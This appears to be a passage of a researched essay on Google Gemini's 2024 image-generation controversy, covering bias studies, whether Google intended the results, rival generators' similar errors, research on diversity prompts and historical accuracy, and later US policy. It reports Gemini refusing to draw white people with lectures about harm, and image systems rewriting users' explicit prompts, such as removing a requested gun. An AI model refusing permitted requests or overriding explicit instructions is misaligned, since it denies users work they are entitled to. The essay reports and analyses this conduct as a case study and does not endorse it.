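| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
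| Arya (Gab, a right-wing social network) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in the other 93% of its answers. It was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory. Schaul (2026) notes in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that many scholars consider giving both sides a political position too. The 30-word limit may have hurt models that usually give longer answers with more context, as Anthropic complained.

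Studies using other methods reached different results about Gemini's political leaning. Yuksel, Catalbas and Oc (2025), in *Language-Dependent Political Bias in AI*, gave Gemini and ChatGPT a political orientation test in 14 languages. Gemini scored further left than ChatGPT, and both models' results changed with the language. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had four models write neutral summaries of 1,018 political news stories, then compared the summaries with coverage from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. Gemini's summaries tended to be to the right of the other models' summaries.

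The tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Orientation tests and role-plays push a model to take a position, and the positions Gemini takes resemble those of its competitors. An open question about a policy lets a model describe the debate, which Gemini now does more evenly than most. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) criticised orientation tests because people rarely make a chatbot choose from a fixed list of answers. Gemini also often refuses to answer such tests. When Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, only Gemini and Claude had safeguards against taking sides that were hard to get around.

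*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the study that most closely matches the 2024 complaint. It gave models identical requests about opposing subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan, and had another AI model compare the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5% for treating the two sides with similar tone and framing, where a higher score means less bias. This was one of the better results among the commercial models. On a separate test of whether a model helps both sides or declines both, it scored 91%, the highest of the commercial models listed. Gemini now seldom helps one side and refuses the other, at least on American political topics, but it often still words its answers to the two sides differently.

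Critics can cite Gemini's improvement in support of their case. If Google could make its chatbot this balanced after a public scandal, the training data didn't make the earlier slant unavoidable, and the company could have reduced it sooner. Phan and colleagues sharply reduced bias in a small open model with only about 1,000 training prompts, which supports the view that a fix was feasible. But a company can leave a fault in place because it agrees with the result, hasn't measured the fault or is in a hurry.

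None of these tests can show what happened to the pictures. They examined later models, mostly through text, so their results are more relevant to the refusals, which probably came from the chat model, than to the images of popes and soldiers. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) does include images, but it tested ChatGPT.

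The tests also measure the models' output, not their makers' motives. When OpenAI objected to the 2025 survey, Westwood and his colleagues replied that they had studied how users see the models and had not set out to "assess the motivations of AI companies", according to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. To learn why Gemini refused to draw a white couple, researchers would need the guidelines, training examples and internal messages of the people who built it.

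## Whether Google intended the results

In a December 2024 interview with The Free Press, reported by UnHerd (2024), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said AI companies' political slant was "100% intentional." He added, "That's how you get black George Washington at Google." Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, had already accused Gemini of "deliberately" giving inaccurate information that suited Google's politics, according to Reason. Writing for Google, Raghavan said of the results, "This wasn't what we intended."

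The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to, because Gemini produced several kinds of results. Google could have wanted Gemini to vary the people in its pictures without wanting a Black George Washington. Even if it wanted both, it might not have wanted Gemini to refuse a request for a white couple. What Google's staff knew before the launch is a separate question, since companies sometimes release products with faults they know about but don't want.

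### Variety by default

Google meant Gemini to show a range of people when a request didn't specify whom to show. Raghavan said so, and Jack Krawczyk promised to keep doing it. Andreessen said that large groups of people at AI companies set policies, write them down and "encode them into these systems", which is a fair description of this part of the product.

It is less clear how much variety Google wanted. Raghavan's example of football players of more than one ethnicity could describe three white players and one Black player, or a mixed group with no white players. Users extracted an instruction for equal representation from Gemini, but Google never confirmed it. Google evidently wanted fewer white people than an uncorrected generator would draw, though nobody has shown that it wanted them to be rare.

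### Historical scenes

No published document or witness shows that anyone at Google wanted Gemini to depict Black senators in 1850 or Asian soldiers in the German army. Critics usually infer that Google intended these results because it told Gemini to vary the people in its pictures and applied that rule to every picture. But people rarely think of every case that a rule covers. A shop that emails all its customers a birthday discount will eventually email someone who has died, and it is responsible for that email even though nobody there wanted to send it.

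Andreessen's argument has the same gap. He argued that because people write policies, they intend what users see, but the remarks UnHerd printed include nothing specific about how Google built Gemini. He also slightly weakened his "100%" claim by adding that what users experience is "overwhelmingly" intentional, which leaves room for accidents.

The fall in Google's market value, which Solana put at more than $70 billion, doesn't settle whether Google intended the results either. Someone could have wanted the pictures and misjudged how the public would react. The pictures of German soldiers are better evidence against intention because they make little sense as propaganda.

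### The refusals

Raghavan was most specific in denying that Google intended the refusals: "We did not want Gemini to refuse to create images of any particular group." No inside account contradicts him, but none explains how the refusals came about.

The results may have originated in a fear of offensive pictures. In March 2025, WIRED published *Inside Google's Two-Year Frenzy to Catch Up With OpenAI*, an investigation based on interviews with more than 50 current and former employees. Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025) summarised WIRED's findings about the image generator. Before the release, employees tested a version without safeguards. One former employee said the prompt "rapist" tended to produce dark-skinned people.

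A company that saw such results would have good reason to train its chatbot to be careful about race, which could explain why Gemini became too cautious in general. But it doesn't explain the pattern of refusals well. The danger in this case was a degrading picture of a Black person, so training against such pictures should have made Gemini more hesitant to depict Black people than white people. Users mostly found it more hesitant to depict white people.

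OpenAI's DALL-E had a similar imbalance. When Albergotti asked it for "white people doing white people things", it replied that it was there to help create "positive and respectful content" and prompted him to name an activity. He tried "white cultural heritage activities" and got two black boxes. "Black people participating in Black culture" produced people in traditional African clothes, drumming and dancing. The first request sounds like a joke, so the comparison is not exact, but "white cultural heritage activities" is about as vague as the request DALL-E accepted.

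Each company could have written a rule against glorifying white people or accidentally trained the imbalance into its model. Outsiders would see the same refusals in both cases.

### Two inside accounts of the warnings

The WIRED investigation and Solana's article for Pirate Wires both report that employees raised problems before the launch. They describe almost opposite problems.

According to WIRED, the testers feared that Gemini would produce racist pictures. They asked for more time and urged the product team to stop users from generating images of people at all, because the tool might portray them insensitively. Solana reported that people had warned the team about "overdiversification", and that the team knew its elaborate system for adding diversity made even harmless results worse.

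Both accounts could be true if the generator without safeguards stereotyped people, as other companies' generators did, and Google added a correction that someone then noticed went too far. Android Authority suggested a similar sequence, writing that Google "seemed to veer too far in the other direction" after the testers' feedback. The outlet inferred this order of events, and Google would probably have added some correction even without the feedback. OpenAI had used one since 2022, and AP reported that Google's own researchers had warned that year about the social risks of image generators.

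The accounts are harder to reconcile on how much influence ethics and safety staff had. In WIRED's, testers asked for a delay and a ban on pictures of people but got neither. In Solana's, the Responsible AI team pushed for the rewriting system, and diversity work took up about half of the engineering hours. Google may have accepted these employees' proposals for a feature but overruled their requests for a delay. A fix for stereotypes lets a product go ahead, whereas a ban on pictures of people removes much of what users want from it.

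Solana also described poor communication within the company. Thousands of people worked on parts of the product, rarely together, and the team lost or ignored offers of help from elsewhere in the company. The trust and safety staff working on Gemini did not build on policies that the Search team had established over many years. Nobody Solana spoke to could name a person responsible for the failure. If this account is accurate, asking what "Google" knew can be misleading, because one team may have known about a fault when the executive who approved the launch did not.

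### What anonymous witnesses can establish

Most of this testimony is anonymous, and some of it comes from very few people. WIRED's 50 interviews covered two years of work on Bard and Gemini, so most of those employees may have known nothing about the image generator. The detail about the prompt "rapist" comes from one interviewee. Solana said the people who told him about the "overdiversification" warning were close to the project, but he did not say how many there were.

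Witnesses also have reasons to shape their accounts. A former employee who asked for a delay looks wise after a scandal, and an employee who dislikes Google's diversity policies has a reason to blame them. But the two publications had different sympathies, and both found people who said the team had heard about problems before the launch, so there were probably warnings of some kind. The accounts are much weaker evidence for the exact wording of a warning, and almost no evidence for claims about what managers privately wanted.

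Solana defined "overdiversification" as "erasing white people from human history", but that is his own interpretation. An engineer could have used the word for a set of four office workers that included no white person. If so, the team knew that its correction was too strong but may never have seen Gemini's pictures of medieval kings.

Google has answered only part of this. WIRED reported that reviewers had also tried to delay Bard, the chatbot's first version, in 2023, and that managers overruled them. Google replied that none of the teams with a say in approving or stopping a launch had recommended against it. That reply doesn't address the pictures, and it would still be true if a tester with no formal say over the launch had objected strongly.

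Whether or not Solana's sources are right, Google did not set out to depict history falsely. If they are right, Google took a risk that it knew about, at least in outline. Otherwise, it overlooked a risk that a careful company would have found by asking the model for an image of a pope. Knowing about the risk would be the more serious failing, because more testing would not have been enough unless someone also acted on the results.

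### The same pictures from other companies

Reporters found the same mistakes in at least two products from companies with different cultures, which suggests that Google's culture alone did not cause Gemini's pictures.

Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) reported on 1 March, eight days after Google's pause, that Meta's image generator, Imagine, drew Black popes and racially mixed groups of Founding Fathers. It drew a group of Asian women when asked for people in American colonial times, and only women when asked for professional American football players, almost all of whom are men.

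Meta's Imagine did not respond to "pope", but it drew Black popes when asked for a group of popes. In Instagram, it rejected prompts containing "Nazi" or "slave". Meta had evidently blocked these words either because it expected trouble or because it had seen what happened to Google, but it had not fixed the underlying fault.

Adobe is the more useful comparison because it differs from Google in more ways. *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini* (Albergotti, 2024) described Adobe as a traditionally structured company that had never been "a hotbed of employee activism". Adobe had trained its image generator, Firefly, on stock, openly licensed and public-domain pictures. Yet Firefly generated pictures of Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany, Black Vikings, and Black men and women at the constitutional convention of 1787. When Albergotti asked for a comic-book character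 who was an old white man, one of the four pictures matched the request, and the others showed a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman.

Adobe said that Firefly "isn't meant for generating photorealistic depictions of real or historical events" and called the pictures "inadvertently off base". It also said it tested Firefly's output to make sure it matched "the reality of the world we live in". That aim could have caused the error. Adobe reportedly favoured ethnicities common in the user's region, and a generator that applied the ethnic mix of today's American population to the German army of 1945 would draw some Black soldiers.

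Albergotti concluded that the fault was "inherent in the architecture" of generative AI, but his evidence supports the narrower claim that the companies made similar decisions and that their systems were similarly bad at recognising when those decisions should not apply. As he explained, designers at these companies had tried to prevent racist stereotypes, and their efforts also affected historical scenes. The test of Imagen 2 outside Gemini suggests that the technology alone did not cause the error.

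These were small tests, each by a single reporter, and they concern the historical pictures more than the refusals. Among the competitors in these reports, only OpenAI's tool refused to draw white people; neither Axios nor Albergotti reported that Meta's or Adobe's did. Google's culture is therefore a less convincing explanation for the pictures of popes and soldiers than for the refusals.

### A belief the whole industry might share

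The comparison doesn't refute Andreessen, because his charge was against AI companies in general. He said they were "born woke" and that most of the people who work at them agree with the result. On this view, it is unsurprising that Meta's and Adobe's image generators produced the same kind of pictures, since the companies hire from the same places and their staff hold similar opinions.

A belief can be ideological even if a whole industry holds it, and agreement can make a political assumption harder to notice because nobody objects to it. Someone who believes that showing fewer white people is always an improvement holds a political view, whether they work at Google or Adobe. But if critics accuse the whole industry of ideology, they can no longer support the charge with facts specific to Google, such as the firing of James Damore or the demands of a diversity group at its investment arm.

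They also have to rule out commercial explanations, which would apply across the industry too. These companies all sell to customers of every ethnicity and have reason to fear a scandal over racism.

Complaints from Adobe's customers are some evidence against the purely commercial explanation. Albergotti found that some customers had complained about Firefly in May 2023, nine months before the Gemini affair. One was making a comic with an elderly white man in it and objected that Firefly "insists on giving me a 'diverse' mix of images". A company that wanted only to please its customers should have fixed this, but Albergotti got much the same result in March 2024. However, Adobe could easily have missed a few complaints on a forum, or it may have feared a racism scandal more than annoying some of its customers.

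It is also hard to see a single political programme behind such uneven results. DALL-E usually added at least one woman to pictures of Wall Street bankers, racing drivers and lawyers at elite firms, but almost none of those pictures included people of colour. Its golfers and pickleball players were all white. Imagine's team of female football players does not follow from any familiar progressive demand. Companies may well have shared a political belief about representation, but users saw it applied inconsistently and often with absurd results.

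### Haste and neglect

The main alternative explanation to deliberate bias is that Google was in a hurry. Dave Willner, who had recently led trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the diversity measure "wasn't exactly elegant". He thought the problem was solvable, but that Google had probably not given the people working on it enough resources to solve it in the time available. Willner had no inside knowledge of Gemini, but he had held a comparable job at OpenAI, which released the image generator DALL-E 3.

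WIRED's reporting on Bard fits his guess. After ChatGPT's release, Google gave the Bard team 100 days to build a competitor. Sissie Hsiao, who led it, said the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast". Google's responsible innovation team normally took months to review an AI system, but Google pressed it to move faster. The reviewers worked evenings and weekends but still could not keep up with new models and features.

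About 80,000 people helped Google test Bard, and early versions had obvious problems. When asked for the biography of anyone with a name of Indian origin, the chatbot would describe a Bollywood actor, and it would describe a man with a Chinese name as a computer scientist. These problems may have taught the company to look for racial stereotypes but not for the opposite error.

A Bloomberg column at the time argued that Google was ignoring its ethics staff. Bloomberg's news report *Google Trims Jobs in Trust and Safety* (2024) gives this some support. Employees responsible for making Google's AI safe and accurate had struggled with low morale for a year and felt they had little power as the company sped up its releases. Google was also cutting jobs in a trust and safety group while asking its members to be on call over the weekend to test Gemini. The cuts are weak evidence of neglect, because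 they affected fewer than ten people out of about 250, none of whom worked directly on Gemini, and Google said it had planned them long before.

Haste explains why Google failed to find or fix the fault, but not why the fault took the form it did. A rushed team could as easily have released a generator that drew only white people. Haste also doesn't explain Adobe's errors well, because Firefly was still making them about a year after it became available. And if Solana's source was right about the engineering hours, Google had put a great deal of effort into diversity but neglected to check the results.

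Fear of criticism is part of the explanation. A company that has been accused of racism before, and expects to be accused again, will spend its limited time preventing that accusation. Ben Thompson considered this motive in Stratechery before he settled on ideology, and thought it "just as bad". He argued that Google was giving up on its mission to organise the world's information in order to avoid bad press. On this explanation, the error resulted from what managers chose to worry about, so it was more than an oversight, even if no one at Google held a political view.

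### What Google changed

After the affair, Google asked trust and safety staff to volunteer for standby shifts so that it could begin "rapid adversarial testing on high priority topics" at short notice. It told Bloomberg that its reorganisation would eventually let it add trust and safety roles. WIRED later reported that the changes included 15 trust and safety posts and a new set of principles for Gemini. According to Quartz, which also summarised the investigation, Hsiao gave the team time to fix the image generator before it resumed producing images of people in August.

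A company might announce more time and more testers because it believed its process had failed, or because it wanted the public to think it believed that. The long pause is somewhat more persuasive than the announcements because it put Google at a disadvantage for six months, when its chatbot could not draw people and its competitors' products could. The pause was also much longer than the delay that, according to WIRED, Google had refused its testers before the launch. None of these changes shows that Google gave up on depicting a range of people by default, and it had never said that it would.

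### What each reading has to concede

The evidence does not support the claim that Google set out to falsify history. It shows only that Google intended Gemini to depict a range of people by default, and other companies' image generators produced similar images of popes and soldiers. People who blame Google's politics can still argue that a political belief shaped that default and made its errors easy to overlook. Their best remaining evidence is that Gemini refused some requests for images of white people, but no witness has said that anyone ordered those refusals.

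WIRED's account, in which testers asked for a delay and did not get one, supports the ethics reading. But anyone who holds that reading has to accept that Google did not simply forget about fairness. If Solana is right, a team with "responsible" in its name promoted the system that failed. Margaret Mitchell could still answer that the team used bad methods, but she could no longer blame the failure only on engineers who had more power than the ethicists.

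The safety reading depends heavily on which warnings Google received. If someone warned the team that its correction was too strong, the lesson is about a company releasing a product with a known fault. If the only warnings were about racist pictures, Google fixed the problem its testers had found and created another that none of them is known to have foreseen. That would be much closer to what Yishan Wong and Zvi Mowshowitz feared, although a few test prompts would still have revealed the new problem.

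## Whether image generators can be both diverse and historically accurate

Even if Google had caught the fault before launch, it would still have needed a way to fix it. Deleting the diversity instruction would probably have made the popes white again, but it would also have made nearly all the doctors and executives white men again. A good fix would depict popes accurately while keeping the doctors varied. Researchers have tried several fixes since 2024, mostly on other companies' image generators.

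### What a diversity prompt costs

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to the Gemini case. The researchers measured demographic factuality, meaning how closely the races and sexes in a picture of an event match those of the people who took part in it. They tested OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and an older version of Stable Diffusion, but could not include Gemini because Google had switched off its pictures of people.

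They assembled 756 pairs, each matching a historical event with a group of people who took part in it. The events were from 1700 onwards and spanned six continents. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, proposed the pairs and then used Wikipedia passages to identify which races or sexes had been present. Two people checked 130 of its answers and found about 93% correct.

The generators drew each group with and without a diversity prompt. The prompt was either a request for people from diverse racial groups or a statement that anyone could belong to the group regardless of skin colour or race. Software then found the faces in each picture and sorted them into seven racial categories.

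The main score is the share of those seven categories that the picture gets right, either by showing people who were there or by leaving out people who were not. Suppose a picture of the Founding Fathers, who were all white, shows white, Black and East Asian men. It correctly includes white people and leaves out four other categories, so it scores five out of seven, or 71%. The score is crude, because a picture in which every founder was Black would also get five out of seven, although most people would call it a worse mistake.

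By this measure, DALL-E 3 was 64.9% accurate on race when given a plain request. Either diversity prompt reduced that to about 56.5%, or roughly four categories out of seven instead of four and a half. The results varied considerably from case to case. The diversity prompts made the pictures more racially varied in 54.7% of cases, and in nearly two-thirds of those, or about 35% of all cases, the pictures also became less accurate.

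Pictures made without a diversity prompt were often inaccurate too. Those from DALL-E 3 contained on average 1.3 more racial groups than had really taken part. Some of the extra groups may be classification errors, since software that mistakes a white man for a Latino one will count a group that isn't in the picture.

OpenAI may have added diversity instructions of its own. Hammad and Sowah (2025) report in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* that DALL-E 3 automatically rewrote prompts sent through its programming interface. "A Doctor" became a South Asian woman in a well-lit clinic. When they added an instruction not to modify the prompt, the system still rewrote it, and the new version described a Middle Eastern man. Wan and colleagues used the same interface, so their plain requests may have reached the generator with a diversity instruction they had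 not written. That can't be the whole explanation, because Stable Diffusion, which they ran themselves without a company's rewriting step, scored only 63.7% on the plain requests. Its score also fell less than DALL-E 3's with the diversity prompts, to 60.8% and 58.6%.

Other research confirms that generators make historical errors even without a diversity instruction. *Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) examined 30,000 pictures made by three publicly available generators from prompts such as "A person listening to music in the 18th century". Some showed headphones in the 18th century or a laptop in the 1930s. The generators also tied each period to a style of picture, such as engravings for the 17th century and black and white for the 1930s. Asking one of them for a photorealistic picture often did not change the style. The generators had apparently learned what pictures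 from a period look like, which does not require learning who lived then or what they owned.

The races and sexes in these pictures often differed from a language model's estimates of what was plausible for the period. The researchers therefore measured how much two kinds of AI disagreed, not how well either matched the historical record. Their prompts also didn't name a country, although a plausible 17th-century person would look different in Mali, Japan and the Netherlands.

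Imagen 2 drew medieval England accurately when a reporter used it without Gemini. Kings and popes are easy to depict accurately because painters and film-makers have made so many pictures of them. For less familiar events, Google would have needed to do more than remove the instruction.

### Giving the generator the facts

Wan and colleagues tried three ways to restore accuracy. All of them kept the diversity prompt but had a language model work on the request before DALL-E 3 drew the image. In the simplest, the model only reasoned step by step. In another, it first listed who had taken part in the event, using only what it had learned in training. In the last, it turned Wikipedia passages about the participants into instructions for the image. The table shows the accuracy on race, which was 64.9% for a plain request.

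| Added to the diversity prompt | Prompt asking for diverse racial groups | Prompt saying anyone could belong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.6% | 56.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% | 62.9% |
| Facts the model remembered | 66.1% | 60.9% |
| Facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 69.5% |

Looking up the facts more than offset the loss of accuracy caused by the diversity prompt. It also reduced the number of wrongly added racial groups to about one per picture, compared with about two when the diversity prompt was used alone. This is good evidence for Margaret Mitchell's view that a system should consider what kind of picture the user wants.

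But the test probably favours the Wikipedia method. GPT-4o had prepared the answer key from Wikipedia passages, and the repair relied on passages found by the same kind of search. If Wikipedia was misleading about an event, the picture could repeat the key's error and still score well. The researchers also tested only historical events, so they did not check whether a system with this repair would still draw a varied set of doctors.

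Even when given the facts, DALL-E 3 got about two categories in seven wrong. Some of these errors may again come from the sorting software. But the language model also has to pass its instructions to the image generator intact, and the generator can still produce an image that doesn't match a correct description.

Step-by-step reasoning also failed. The language model sometimes established that only men had taken part in an event, then planned how to add women because the prompt had asked for diversity. Zvi Mowshowitz had accused Google of overriding common sense that its model already had, and the same problem was observed here. A model can correctly identify who took part in an event and still draw someone else if its instructions rank variety above accuracy.

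The experiment gives less support to Yishan Wong's fear that nobody can predict how a model will respond to an instruction, because two differently worded prompts lowered DALL-E 3's accuracy by almost the same amount. Google could have detected such a consistent loss by running a list of historical requests with and without its own instruction.

### Asking how often a trait would appear

Mowshowitz had suggested his own fix within days of Google's pause. The system would leave the user's request unchanged, ask the language model how often to expect various traits in the scene, and then apply some formula to the answers. He thought this would also handle requests that specified a trait, since a request for a white scientist already settles how often the scientist should be white.

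The nearest test of this idea is the version of Wan and colleagues' experiment in which the model wrote down remembered facts, and its results were mixed. The remembered facts improved on the diversity prompt alone in both cases, but in one they left DALL-E 3 less accurate than a plain request did. These results are well short of the 99% success Mowshowitz expected, though the figures aren't directly comparable because his was the share of requests that would turn out acceptably. He also had in mind popes and medieval kings, whereas the experiment covered three centuries of events around the world, many of them presumably obscure. His method also would not have left in place a diversity prompt that could counteract the facts.

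The method works well for "a US senator in 1850". The language model should answer that the senator would never be a woman or Black, and any sensible formula would use those answers to produce a white man.

The Verge's prompt, "a US senator from the 1800s", is a little harder. Two Black men, Hiram Revels and Blanche Bruce, entered the Senate in the 1870s, so Black senators existed in that century but were very rare. A rule that allows anything historically possible could put a Black senator in every set of four pictures, which would badly mislead users about the Senate. The designers would have to decide how rare a trait must be before the system leaves it out.

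The accurate mix of people for the prompt "a doctor" depends on which country's doctors the user means. Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, notes that women became the majority of German doctors in 2022. Hammad and Sowah quote a figure of 39% for the United States. Some requests name the place, as in Baum and Villasenor's examples of street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo, which should show the mix of people who live there. When a request doesn't name a place, the system can guess from the user's location, as Meta's image generator seemed to do. When asked for a politician through a Pakistani phone number, it put a Pakistani flag in 86% of the pictures, and with a Ghanaian number it drew Ghanaian flags.

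Knowing how common a group is does not settle how often an image generator should show it. Fewer than 3% of Germany's professional firefighters are women, according to Peinl. If a generator matched that figure, nearly nine out of ten sets of four pictures would show only men. That may suit someone who wants to show the profession as it is, but it may not suit someone making a recruitment poster. Including one woman in every set would make women 25% of the firefighters, which Peinl considered too many but a researcher who wanted equal numbers would consider too few.

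An image generator's output can differ greatly from real frequencies without any single picture being false. In Hammad and Sowah's test, DALL-E 3 drew mostly women for 28 of 30 occupations. Women made up 73% of its pilots, though they are about 6% of real ones. Each picture is possible because some pilots are women, but a child who saw a hundred of them would get the wrong idea about who flies planes. The child would also be misled by the two versions of Stable Diffusion in the test, which drew only men as doctors.

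Unflattering roles make the choice even harder. Peinl asked for "a thug", and a generator based on Stable Diffusion drew a Black face all four times. When the language model Mistral rewrote the prompt to avoid bias, the result was four white men. A language model's estimate of how often a thug "would be expected" to be Black could be the same stereotype the designers wanted to remove. The designers would probably want one formula for surgeons and another for criminals, and would have to defend both.

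### Leaving the decision to a language model

A company could also let a capable language model judge each request instead of writing a formula. Peinl tested this by asking four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral, to look for likely bias in a prompt and write four new versions of it. Three publicly available generators then made images from those versions.

Rewriting the prompts had a large effect on requests about jobs. One generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, drew people who were not white 25% of the time from the original prompts. The share rose to about 55% when three of the language models rewrote the prompts, and to 48% when Meta's did. The models varied the gender ratio by job, generally specifying two women in a set of four doctors but at most one in a set of four soldiers.

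Peinl also included five prompts based on the viral Gemini pictures. The models handled requests such as "king of England" and "Viking" mostly correctly. In its rewritten prompts, Mistral's model included three female kings in a set of four, and a person of colour. OpenAI's included a female pope, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated a Black pope instead, apparently because the rewritten prompt also mentioned "blending cultural influences".

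That last mistake is better evidence for the safety reading than most of what happened with Gemini. Neither the user's prompt nor the language model's rewrite specified a Black pope. The image model produced one from a loose phrase in the rewrite, which would have led a reader to expect a woman. The study used only five historical prompts and four pictures for each combination of models, too few to show how often this happens.

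Long, detailed requests caused more trouble than historical ones. The models rewriting the prompts flagged many potential problems in them, removed a gun that a user had requested for a soldier, and gave a "Russian model" black skin. To a user, this would look like Gemini's habit of changing explicit requests. Peinl suggested telling the models not to change elaborate prompts, which should be easy to do.

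The method was also slow. On a university's computers, the language model needed about 20 seconds to analyse and rewrite a prompt, while one of the generators drew four pictures in 14 seconds. Two smaller models took around half a second, but the one Peinl describes often failed to predict the bias. It also put "diverse representation" in prompts for pictures of one person, which gives the generator nothing definite to draw. Mowshowitz had assumed that an extra question would take little work compared with drawing the picture. He may still be right, since asking how often a trait occurs takes less work than writing an analysis of bias. But a company that wants quick results for millions of users has a reason to choose the smaller, less reliable model.

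### What the newer generators draw by default

Google and OpenAI have both moved away from the design that failed in 2024, in which a language model wrote a description and a separate model drew it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator embedded in the language model, which can "use everything it knows". Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana*, the product page for Google's current image generators, says they are "built on Gemini". Such a system could in principle use what it learned in training about the Senate of 1850, without having to be given the facts.

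Image generators can still default heavily to white people when a prompt doesn't mention race. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, known as Nano Banana, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 in January 2026. The prompts were "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by the word "photorealistic". Each generator produced 400 pictures per prompt, or 1,600 in total. Software classified 95.9% of the people in Google's pictures and 96.9% of those in OpenAI's as white. It classified none of the people in Google's pictures as Black or Asian.

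Google's generator drew women 93.7% of the time, while OpenAI's drew men 70.6% of the time. OpenAI's results also varied greatly with the prompt's wording. Its pictures of "a human being" showed a man 99% of the time, while its pictures of "someone" showed a woman 73% of the time.

The racial figures are less certain than they look, at least for Google. The audit also measured skin tone on a scale of six types. For "a person", about 71% of Google's pictures were darker than the two lightest types, compared with 6% of OpenAI's, so the software had put people with quite different skin under the same racial label. Part of the difference may be make-up and warm colouring, which the audit reported on many of the women. Still, the software recognised no one as Black or Asian in 1,600 attempts by Google's generator, which was therefore not showing the range of people that Google said it wanted in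 2024.

Users of the Gemini app might get different results, because the audit used the companies' programming interfaces, and an app can add its own instructions or use information about the user. Different prompts might also change the results. DALL-E 3 drew only young white men when Baum and Villasenor asked for "a successful person", but mostly women for almost every job that Hammad and Sowah tried. Google has also updated its generator since the audit. By August 2026 it was using Nano Banana 2, according to The Express Tribune's *Alphabet rolls back AI image generation in Google Earth over policy violations* (2026).

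Images can also stereotype people through the roles they give them. In December 2025, The Guardian's *Google's AI Nano Banana Pro accused of generating racialised 'white saviour' visuals* described dozens of requests for a picture of "volunteer helps children in Africa". All but two of the pictures showed a white woman surrounded by Black children, often with grass-roofed huts behind them, and some carried the logos of large charities that had nothing to do with them. Because the pictures include both Black and white people, they could pass a check that only counted races. Mitchell's method would do better, since it is easy to foresee that a charity worker might use the tool to find an illustration.

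More capable generators also strengthen Chris Gilliard's objection. He doubted that there was a right way for AI to make pictures of the past, and a generator that renders uniforms, faces and lettering better can make a false picture more convincing. *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025) reports that Nano Banana Pro produced pictures supporting all 30 false claims tested. The claims were about politicians, health and well-known brands, but nothing suggests that the generator would have been less likely to illustrate a false event from 1850.

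Some researchers now correct the generator itself instead of the prompt. *FAIRFLOW* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines two publicly available generators, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, which still drew stereotyped people for many occupations. To find where the stereotypes arose, the researchers ran a generator on two prompts from the same random starting point, copied the output of one layer (a stage of the model's processing) from one run into the other, and measured how much the picture changed. A few layers had most of the influence. Adding small learned adjustments at those layers made the people more varied without retraining the model or changing the user's prompt.

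This partly answers Offert and Phan's complaint that OpenAI had fixed the user and not the model. But Chen and colleagues concentrated on present-day occupations. If a company applied the same adjustment to every request, users would have no hidden sentence to extract. But the adjustment would alter images of historical senators as well as present-day surgeons, so someone would still have to decide when to switch it off.

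### What the defaults say about Google

Both sides in the Gemini dispute have to explain the new results. Critics who thought Google had corrected an imaginary problem have to explain why two leading companies' generators drew almost only white people in 2026. Those who saw the 2024 pictures as a natural result of Google's politics have to explain the same figure, since Google presumably did not replace most of its staff in two years. They could plausibly reply that the scandal frightened the company into dropping a policy its employees still favoured. But that would mean public pressure can outweigh the staff's views, which makes those views a poorer guide to what the product will draw.

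None of these studies repeated the comparison that best supported the political-bias reading, in which Gemini drew Black couples but refused to draw white ones. A generator could show white people by default and still refuse prompts that include the word "white".

The studies also can't show why Google's generator draws what it does. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* mostly avoids the question, but suggests that Google may have overcorrected a bias towards men. But DALL-E 3 also drew mostly young white women before OpenAI added its diversity instruction. Nano Banana's people fit that description closely, so its preference for women could just as easily have arisen without any correction by Google. Google may also have kept a diversity instruction in its app and left it out of the programming interface that the audit used.

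## How the readings competed in public debate and US policy

The three readings of the Gemini affair began as arguments among commentators over who had been harmed, what "safety" meant, and whether a politically biased AI could also be a deadly one. By July 2025 the political-bias reading had reached the White House, and President Donald Trump cited the images in an executive order on the AI that federal agencies buy.

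### Who was harmed

Some news coverage focused on Gemini's images of people of colour in Nazi uniform. Zvi Mowshowitz accused The New York Times of reversing the story by doing this, making it about unfairness to people of colour. He thought the main fact was that Gemini refused to draw white people, often with a lecture about harm, but readily drew people of other races.

Mike Solana made a similar complaint about Google's staff. Several people told him that the Gemini team had adopted the press's view that the images of Black and Asian Nazis were the real offence. He expected more failures because he thought the team had misunderstood why its launch went wrong. He also criticised Sundar Pichai's memo for not specifying what had broken the public's trust.

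The disagreement had practical consequences. A company that sees the problem as offensive pictures of Nazis can block the word "Nazi", as Meta did in Instagram, but a user who asks for a picture of a white scientist will still be refused.

Mowshowitz's complaint is fair about emphasis but not about content, since the Times account that the Bangkok Post reprinted reported that Gemini drew Black couples and refused to draw white ones. The Times also ran Ross Douthat's column, which treated the soldiers as the lesser problem. Douthat allowed that Google might simply have programmed its AI to vary the people in stock pictures, but other responses looked to him more like an "underlying worldview". Gemini had responded with a lecture about "harmful stereotypes" when users asked for an image in the style of Norman Rockwell, the painter of small-town America, and had offered pictures of Lenin but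 not of Hitler.

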